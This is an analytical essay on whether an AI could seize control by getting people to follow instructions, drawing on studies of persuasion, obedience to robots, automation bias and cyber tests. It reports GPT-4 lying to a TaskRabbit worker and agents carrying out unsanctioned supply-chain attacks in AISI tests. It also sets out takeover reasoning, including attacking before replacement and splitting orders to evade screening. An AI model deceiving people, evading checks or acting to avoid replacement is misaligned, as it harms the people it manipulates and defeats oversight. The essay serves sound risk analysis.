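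Noise matters much less in a group because it mostly cancels out. If each of 1,000 people independently takes the stairs with a probability of 0.6, the share who do so will be between 57 and 63 per cent on about 95 days in 100. A system that knows the average can plan for the group with confidence, though it will be wrong about 40 per cent of the individuals. The noise cancels only when people's choices are independent, which they aren't when something like a fire alarm makes everyone take the stairs.

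### Steering people's choices

Someone who can predict which messages will work can use that skill to do harm. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from a list.

Predicting one person's reaction is harder, but knowing that person's earlier reactions helps. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) found that models predicted a person's new ratings of messages better when they had that person's past ratings. Noise in the ratings still limited the models' accuracy. A rating of how effective a message seems is only indirect evidence of what the reader will do.

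A system can also learn to steer people without using language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained neural networks to imitate people's choices in simple tasks, then used the networks to develop an adversary that could push real people towards particular choices. The adversary succeeded in all three tasks they tested. In one, people chose between options for rewards, and the adversary set the rewards before each choice. The other two tested people's ability to hold back a response and their decisions in a social game.

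These adversaries were far from generally intelligent, but they worked in very simple settings where they controlled the rewards or the order of events, and they could practise on a simulated person as often as their developers wanted. An AI that emails strangers controls much less and learns the results more slowly.

Later researchers studied more everyday uses of AI. One group modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to choose explanations that would push people towards a particular decision. Many people changed their decisions, often without noticing anything odd about the explanations. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) describes an attack that exploits the order in which people make their decisions. In both cases people were already using an AI to help them decide, which gave the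 attacker a way to influence them that a stranger sending a message wouldn't have.

### Habits and reasoning opponents

Suppose Ann hides a coin in one hand and Ben guesses which. Ann uses her right hand 70 per cent of the time without realising it. If Ben always points to her right hand, he wins 70 per cent of the rounds. He can discover her habit by counting her past choices, even if he isn't cleverer than Ann and doesn't know why she has it.

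Now suppose Ann notices what Ben is doing and switches to her left hand. To win, Ben has to foresee the switch, which means reasoning exactly one step further than she does. If he reasons further still and assumes that Ann has foreseen his next move too and gone back to her right hand, he will point there and lose. So he has to know how far she reasons.

Ann can also toss a second coin to decide which hand to use. Ben then wins half the rounds, however capable he is.

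The game separates two ways of exploiting people, one that fits the threshold view and one that fits the gap view. To exploit a habit, a system needs to know about it, and making people better at other things will not protect them, so this is close to an absolute threshold. To exploit people who are reasoning about the system, it has to reason better than they do, so the relative gap matters. Even then, people can limit its advantage by acting at random. If a bank phones back to confirm one payment in ten, chosen at random, a thief cannot predict which payments it will check.

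The helpers in a secret plan are like Ann before she notices, because they don't know that they are in a game. People looking for such plans are like Ann afterwards. A warning can turn a helper into an opponent, and the system's predictions about helpers may then fail all at once, because they were based on the behavior of people who had no reason to be suspicious.

Centaur seems to have learned human habits rather than a general way to predict opponents. Binz and colleagues had it predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in four economic games. It was right about people 64 per cent of the time but about the agent only 35 per cent of the time. Human participants in the original study had also predicted people more accurately than the agent.

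### Forecasting events

AI has become very good at forecasting events, which can mislead people about how well it predicts individuals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI programs estimate the probabilities of future events. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 contest each outscored every bot.

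Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test against some of the best human forecasters.

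The number of cars Tesla delivers in a quarter depends on thousands of buyers, whose individual quirks mostly cancel out. Forecasters can also look up past figures and read the news, and a bot's prediction on Metaculus won't change what the buyers do. None of this helps much in predicting whether a particular clerk will open a parcel, so a system could match the best forecasters and still be poor at predicting what the clerk will do.

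Forecasting would still help an AI to plan. It would have to anticipate strikes, shortages, new laws and its helpers' behaviour, and it may already predict these as well as the people trying to stop it.

### General capability or data about people

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill at predicting people comes automatically with general capability. They compared 85 language models of the same design, trained with amounts of computing power that varied a hundredfold. Those trained with more computing power were steadily better at predicting survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and how people's lives had changed over the years. None had special training for these tasks.

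The researchers then compared 35 larger models from different developers. General ability explained 60 per cent of the differences in how well the models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6 per cent for Pakistanis, about whom the training data probably contained much less. Programming skill was one of the weaker guides to how well a model predicted people, so a system that improves mainly at mathematics and code may not improve as much at predicting people.

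Ziems and colleagues don't expect larger scale alone to improve predictions for at least a third of the psychology experiments. These include some experiments on risky choices, where people differ a lot and the same person may behave differently from one session to the next. When the researchers trained small models on human choices, the larger of these models had no reliable advantage on four of the five hardest experiments. Progress in predicting people's lives was also slow. The best model was 65 per cent accurate at predicting Americans' 2019 survey answers from their answers since 1986, and another five percentage points would take over a thousand times as much computing power.

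Training on behavioural data can bring quicker gains. It improved Centaur's predictions in every experiment, and it helped Chiron most with the size of experimental effects. General-purpose models often make their simulated people too alike, so any difference between groups looks enormous relative to the variation within them. These models' average error in effect size was at least 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for Chiron. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

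These gains don't always carry over to new tasks. When Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. In the vaccination trials, tuning models on pilot data helped them predict individuals only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. A simple regression, which uses no language model, did about as well with the same answers, so the improvement came from having asked people the relevant question.

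General capability and behavioural data have both improved predictions, but for predicting individuals, information about the person seems to matter more than either. An AI with access to someone's messages or purchases would have a large advantage over an equally capable one limited to the public web. Using a larger model may help least with making the AI's own messages more persuasive. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, cited by Ziems and colleagues, found that increasing model size brought sharply diminishing returns in persuasion.

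## How readily people follow instructions from machines

A caretaker gets a message asking him to unlock a side door at six the next morning. Unlocking doors is his job, and he gets a message like this every week. It seems to come from his manager, and it arrived through the building's scheduling app, which has always been right before. The message may also give a good reason, and he sees no harm in opening a door.

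Payment, authority, habit, trust in a tool, persuasion and seeing no harm can all make people comply, and it is often hard to tell which did. Software can pay people only if it has money and an account. It has no authority of its own, so it must act for an institution that has some, or impersonate somebody who does. Habit and trust take months of reliable service to build, although a system that took over a popular app would inherit both. Persuasion requires only a conversation. It may be easiest to give people tasks in which they see no harm, because many steps of a harmful plan are harmless by themselves.

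The surprise party example in the argument from simple instructions assumes that nine in ten helpers would do their errand. In experiments in which machines gave the instructions, the share of people who complied has ranged from under half to everyone.

### Following a faulty robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot they had reason to distrust. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the experiment. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing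 to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. This makes it unlikely that the true rate of following is much below 90 per cent, but a sample of 26 can't show that everybody would follow.

The researchers also tried a stranger instruction on six people, with the robot pointing to a dark room whose entrance was blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. Some later accounts exaggerate this result. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, for example, reports that most people followed the robot's suggestion to enter a dark room, though only two of the six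 did.

People had some reason to follow the robot to the back exit, since the exit was real and a building's emergency robot might well have information about where the fire is. The researchers suspected that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had already made mistakes.

A hidden researcher was controlling the robot, so none of this required an intelligent machine. This supports one part of the argument from simple instructions, that a system doesn't need to be more capable than people for them to comply with it. But people complied because of the label, the smoke and the university building, and a program that emails strangers has none of these.

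Later experiments mostly had results similar to the first. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups. They set off a smoke alarm without warning while a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 per cent followed it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in a virtual copy of such a building chose much the same exits as people in the real one.

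People are also more likely to follow a robot that explains its directions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found this in a simulated emergency where the robot pointed one way and an animated crowd went another.

### Orders from a robot

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. The number who obeyed depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far he was from the volunteer, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey.

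Several researchers have since put a robot in the experimenter's place. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a milder version of Milgram's procedure, with ten buttons and a stated maximum of 150 volts. Twenty people took orders from a robot and twenty from a professor. In each group, 18 pressed every button and two refused near the end. With groups this small, the study would probably not have detected even a 20-percentage-point difference in obedience between robot and professor.

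Most people will never be ordered to give somebody an electric shock, so experiments with boring work may be more relevant. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), James Young and Derek Cormier describe one they ran at the University of Manitoba. They told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked, then asked them to rename computer files for 80 minutes. When somebody tried to stop, the experimenter answered with up to four increasingly firm prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for half the participants and a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice for the other half.

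Far more people stayed to the end for the man than for the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and some carried on even though they thought it might be broken. SWPS University in Poland reports a similar experiment from 2025 with a larger humanoid robot. The difference in obedience was smaller, but people who worked under the robot renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under a human.

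| Experiment | Task | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manitoba | Renaming files | 46% | 86% |
| SWPS University | Renaming files | 63% | 75% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving electric shocks | 90% | 90% |

The file counts matter to anyone planning to rely on such helpers, because a person can comply and still work slowly or carelessly. An experiment that records only who stayed to the end does not measure this.

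A robot's body seems to make little difference to how readily people obey it. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 60 people to look for military vehicles in blurry radar images while a "coach" urged them to keep practising after they asked to stop. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, either in the room or on a live video screen. People continued for up to 11 minutes when a robot urged them to, though they complied less with the robots than with the woman. Whether the robot looked human and whether it was in the room had only weak effects. A second group, who were used to a strict chain of command, showed the same pattern.

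People who obey a vacuum cleaner on a screen might obey a program with no body nearly as readily, at least when it stands in for a researcher whose study they have agreed to join, as these machines did. Obedience fell sharply in one of Milgram's variations, in which the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Strangers are even less likely to obey a system that writes to them, because it is distant and they have no reason to think it is in charge.

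### Trust in a tool

People also follow machines that give advice instead of orders. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence. It can lead a doctor to treat a disease that software wrongly reports, or to overlook one that the software misses.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining an AI's advice often makes people like the system more without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into checking the AI's advice works better.

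Bad advice from an AI can seriously mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists got 79.7 per cent right when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3 and 45.5 per cent right, respectively. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had been trained in AI.

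But doctors also ignore good advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Either the physicians didn't ask it the right questions or they didn't believe many of its answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying its assessments.

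The radiologists were judging a blurry image, and a wrong suggestion was hard to check. The physicians with GPT-4 were working through a written case and could compare the advice with their own reasoning. People may therefore defer most when advice is hardest to check. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, so the size of the effect in ordinary hospitals is uncertain.

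A malicious system could use this kind of trust only if people already relied on that system or on software it had taken over. It would then hardly need to persuade anyone. For example, a warehouse worker who packs whatever item the screen shows will also pack the wrong one if the screen shows it.

### Persuading people to change an answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how often people choose an answer that someone urges on them. They paid participants for each correct answer in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some participants took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human paid for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They warned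 participants that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

| Answer the persuader argued for | Claude | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The right one | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong one | 45.7% | 35.4% |

These percentages overstate the persuaders' influence, because many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the humans' arguments by about 8.

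Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mainly because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument in the same way made no significant difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than the humans when it argued for wrong answers, but not overall.

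This is a problem for a system that relies on the same helper many times. If it replans as Soares described, each new instruction gives the helper another chance to notice a mistake. A system that asks each stranger for only one thing avoids this problem but has to find more strangers.

### Changing opinions

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a language model persuasive by having 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

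Larger models were a little more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Additional training after the initial stage and the instructions given to the model could matter more. Telling a model to present facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others.

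The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Persuasiveness is therefore a poor measure of general ability. Someone watching for a dangerous level of general ability could miss a small model that is very good at changing minds, though such a model couldn't plan a takeover.

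More recent models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters who included four world champions, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

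The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. So its lead came largely from speed and volume, like the lead of a system that runs many copies of itself. It also depended on readers' willingness to read several hundred words at a time, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

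Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to act, beyond changing their minds. The models asked people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. Compared with a chat about something neutral, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

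How much a conversation changed opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective way to get signatures was to let the model mix techniques, such as planning the next step and asking for small commitments first, which raised signing by 23.7 points.

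The AI mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause, which is easier than persuading people to do something they oppose. It also had little success when the act took effort. People could raise money for a charity by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded from the analysis.

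AI can persuade people to give away small amounts of money. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

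These were real actions, but they were small, legal and in support of respectable causes, and the researchers paid people to take part. None of the results shows that an AI could talk someone into risking their job.

### AI that directs people at work

Drivers and couriers for app-based companies already take most of their instructions from software. They do so because the company pays them and the work is ordinary, so their daily routine is better evidence than experiments with robots of whether people will follow a machine's instructions for simple paid tasks. It doesn't show that the software could have devised the business.

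OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes an early case, from 2023, of a language model using a paid stranger. Testers had GPT-4 ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker found the request odd and asked whether the requester was a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied, in one line, that it had poor eyesight, and this was enough for the worker to solve the puzzle. GPT-4 couldn't have done this alone, because a researcher had to operate the website for it.

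Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer test, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, and could email staff at a partner company, Andon Labs, to ask them to restock the shelves. The staff did so, as they had agreed to before the test began. Most of the failures were the model's. It sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and promised to deliver goods in person. Customers also persuaded it to give them discounts.

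Personal agents are giving AI systems more ways to contact people. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. In October, CNA reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. An email from such an agent may come from the user's own address, which gives the agent some of the user's authority with colleagues or suppliers who recognize the name. The number of accounts doesn't show how often people act on such messages or question them.

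People did most of the work in the costliest recent case of deception. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

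The theft is good evidence that patient deceivers can get inside a wealthy company, even one with every reason to expect them. It supports the premise that people will follow a stranger's instructions if the situation looks normal, as a job interview does. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could do the same, since these attackers apparently had a state behind them. An AI could probably write the messages for a sham interview, but to run the whole deception it would have to keep up a false identity for months without anyone noticing an inconsistency.

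### Large groups and loyalty

Some sceptics doubt that an AI could manipulate large numbers of people. They point out that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers more through personal presence, skill at speaking and a record of success than through cleverness. Those advantages are hard to convey through text or video. An AI could use a human "front man", but it would then depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money. They also ask how an AI would learn to manage people, since humans need years of contact with others to learn this and many never become good at it.

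The last objection is weaker than it was, because developers can now train a model on tens of thousands of real conversations and reward whatever changed people's minds, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did. But nobody has shown that training a model to persuade someone in ten minutes also teaches it to lead a movement. The changes in opinion fade over several months, which suggests that leading a movement would take repeated contact.

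The objection about loyalty is strong if an AI needs followers who will take risks for it. It matters less for an instruction chain, where the helpers don't know an AI is involved and can do their part without loyalty, as a courier can deliver a parcel without admiring the sender. But a helper without loyalty has no reason to continue when the work becomes unpleasant, the payment is late or a friend asks what the work is for.

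### Odd and costly requests

The experiments give good reason to expect people to comply when a request is short, undemanding and apparently legitimate, and is part of an activity they have already joined. They also show that compliance falls when one of these conditions is missing. Only two of six people entered the dark room. More than half of the Manitoba participants stopped renaming files before the end when a small robot was in charge, and most quiz takers rejected the wrong answer even while Claude argued for it.

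Nobody has tested the argument directly. Researchers would have to split a job among many strangers who had not agreed to take part in a study, send them unexplained requests, and record how many did their share correctly and told nobody. An ethics committee might allow this for a harmless job like the surprise party, but not for one whose result would be dangerous, so there may never be direct evidence of how people behave when they begin to suspect something.

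Skilled work is another gap in the evidence. Renaming a file or walking to an exit takes no training, and someone who does it badly can try again. A laboratory technician emailed a request to mix two samples has training, an employer and safety rules, and will probably want to know what the samples are. The experiments on authority and trust suggest that many technicians would comply if the email appeared to come from the head of the laboratory and the samples had ordinary labels. They offer almost no guidance on how technicians would respond to an unknown sender who offered money and gave no reason.

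## How defenders and rival AI systems change the risk

A technician who would mix two samples for a stranger is dangerous only if nobody intervenes. The supplier might refuse to send the samples, the head of the laboratory might ask what they are for, or an AI that screens the laboratory's email might flag the request. On the relative view, how dangerous an AI is depends largely on obstacles like these, because anyone who tries to take control has to overcome everyone who opposes them.

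### Concentration and level

A modern tank regiment could have beaten any army of 1815. No general could conquer the world with that regiment today, because other countries also have tanks and anti-tank weapons. The regiment is equally powerful in both cases, but its opponents today are much stronger.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose ten companies each own a system with a capability of 100, and one goes rogue while the other nine oppose it. The ratio formula gives the rogue a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the rogue has a capability of only 20 but the other nine are at 1, its chance rises to 69 per cent, although every system is much weaker than before. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone might worry a lot about the concentration of capability and hardly at all about its level. The commenter on the bullseye essay who argued for this view estimated the chance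 of human extinction at about one in a million per year over the next ten years.

Such a low estimate relies on specialisation. To gain control, a system would have to be close to the best at strategy, hacking, engineering, managing people and running large organisations, while its rivals could each concentrate on one of these. The physicist who wrote the essay compares this to a relay race in which a champion triathlete would lose easily to a team of the world's best runner, swimmer and cyclist.

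Recent evidence counts against this part of the argument. The models that beat the British government's hardest hacking test in late 2026 are general-purpose, and this doesn't seem to have made them much worse at hacking. The relative view can still hold without specialisation, as long as several rivals have general systems of similar strength.

### Early attempts as warnings

The physicist expects the first AIs that attempt a takeover to fail publicly. All people and complex programs have flaws. Developers fix the flaws that spoil an AI's ordinary work, but nobody lets it practise taking over the world, so flaws in that area would remain. One reader objected that companies will train AI to plan strategy, manage people and run large businesses, and that these skills overlap a good deal with the ones a takeover would require.

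In one of the essay's scenarios, each new AI has a one in a million chance of being friendly and a one in a billion chance of being able to take over. If those chances stay the same, a friendly AI comes first about 999 times in 1,000, and people can then use it to guard against the others. Each failed takeover attempt also prompts more safety research, which makes friendly AI likelier. But the scenario assumes that better monitoring cancels out improvements in AI's abilities, so the chance of a takeover stays at one in a billion. Anyone who believes in an absolute threshold would reject that assumption.

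Another reader replied that AI would fail visibly only if it passed through a narrow range of ability, which may not exist. An AI in this range would be clever enough to want control and plan for it, but not clever enough to realise that the plan would fail. Language models' training data also includes many stories about machines that rebel too early. The reader thought that needing to run experiments would delay a capable AI by only a few months, and that nobody had built the monitoring needed to make those months useful.

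Events in 2026 suggest that something like this band exists. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) gained access to real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered during a routine test that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later investigated why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they already trust.

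These models were skilled enough to break in but did not escape notice. That supports the physicist's view, although nobody has reported that any of them was trying to take over the world, and any incidents that went unnoticed would be missing from the record. People also responded as the physicist expected, and AISI tightened the security of its tests. But the warnings have not yet stopped the behaviour. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

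### Whether an attempt is worth it

An AI that could take over might still decide against trying. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists five things that affect this decision:

- how good the AI's best option is if it doesn't attempt a takeover (S)
- how much it would value having taken over (V)
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing (I)
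- how likely it thinks it is to succeed (p)
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it (F)

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these roughly by expected value. In that case, it attempts a takeover when:

p(V − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, I is 10, F is 50 and S is 60. The AI will then try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 79 per cent. Defenders who reduce that chance from 90 to 70 per cent therefore prevent the attempt, even though it would probably have succeeded. They can also change the other quantities.

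| Situation | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 79% |
| Failure costs the AI nothing (F = 0) | 67% |
| Its ordinary work suits it better (S = 80) | 93% |
| Its developers are about to replace it (S = 5) | 39% |

The last row explains why the physicist expects premature attempts. An AI that waits may be overtaken by a stronger one with different aims, or its developers may rewrite its goals, so it has a reason to act while its chances are still poor. A commenter doubted that the warning from a premature attempt would help people, because it would come too late if the stronger newcomers are hostile and would be unnecessary if they are friendly. But the newcomers might be hostile and still beatable by people who have had a year to prepare.

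Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk gets much of its force from assuming an AI that can take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure because it won't fail. If it dislikes lying or killing, it can look for a route that avoids both. Only V and S then matter, and even a slight preference for having control is enough for it to take over. Without that assumption, the AI's decision depends on details that people can influence. He compares this with ordinary crime, which societies prevent partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

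Deterrence works only on an AI that judges its chances reasonably well and has something to lose. An overconfident AI may attack anyway, which would give people a warning but might also do great harm.

### Checks on actions and identities

A plan that works through people eventually has to produce a physical effect, for example when somebody posts a parcel or makes a strand of DNA. Checking the action at that point can work however persuasive the message was that led the person to take it. Many companies that make DNA to order first compare each order with known dangerous sequences.

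One good check can lower a plan's chance of success more than many suspicious helpers can. In the surprise party example, an organiser who waits for each refusal before asking somebody else has an 80 per cent chance of success if each request has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the party. If one unavoidable errand must also pass a check that catches it 90 per cent of the time, her chance falls to 8 per cent. But the check has to flag the errand as suspicious, and every supplier has to use it. A planner could split an order among several companies so that no single part looks dangerous, or find a supplier that doesn't check.

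Defenders can also verify who is asking. A caretaker who gets a message asking him to unlock a door can ring his manager on a number he already has. This stops a stranger posing as the manager. It doesn't help if an AI agent the manager relies on sent the request in the manager's name, and the manager confirms it without looking closely. It also doesn't help when intruders control a tool that everyone in the company trusts, like the AI tool in the Binance theft.

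### How far training reduces compliance

Many employers train staff to spot phishing, in which an attacker sends a legitimate-looking message to get a password or access to a computer. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Over eight months, the researchers ran ten simulated phishing campaigns. They randomly assigned employees to no training or to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone fell for a message.

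Trained employees fell for the messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the yearly security course made no significant difference. In about three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page. The wording of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a link about updating their Outlook password, while about 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

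The study is strong evidence about the training employers usually provide, because it was large, randomised and took place during people's normal work. It is weaker evidence about what better training could do. Employees who completed an interactive version fell for fewer messages afterwards, though people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with.

An effect of 1.7 points, lowering compliance from 90 to 88.3 per cent, would barely change the party organiser's chance of success. It would still be just under 80 per cent, because she can replace anyone who refuses. If the chance that a request exposes the party rose from 1 to 5 per cent, her chance of success would fall to 32 per cent. Training people to report odd requests may therefore protect against an instruction chain much better than training them to refuse, provided somebody reads and connects the reports.

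### AI tools for defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Engineers at AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that let malicious users impersonate others. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

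By late November this had changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that had neglected basic precautions had less room for error.

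The relative view fits these attacks well, because a company that installs its patches and protects its passwords is safer against the same AI than one that doesn't. But defenders have to act as quickly as attackers, and Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that they can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can accept that some of what an AI tries will go wrong, while a hospital that lets an AI change its network might shut down its own wards.

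### The UK's hardest simulated network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of the UK institute's most difficult hacking test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it has no weakness deliberately planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs, with median times and costs.

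| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

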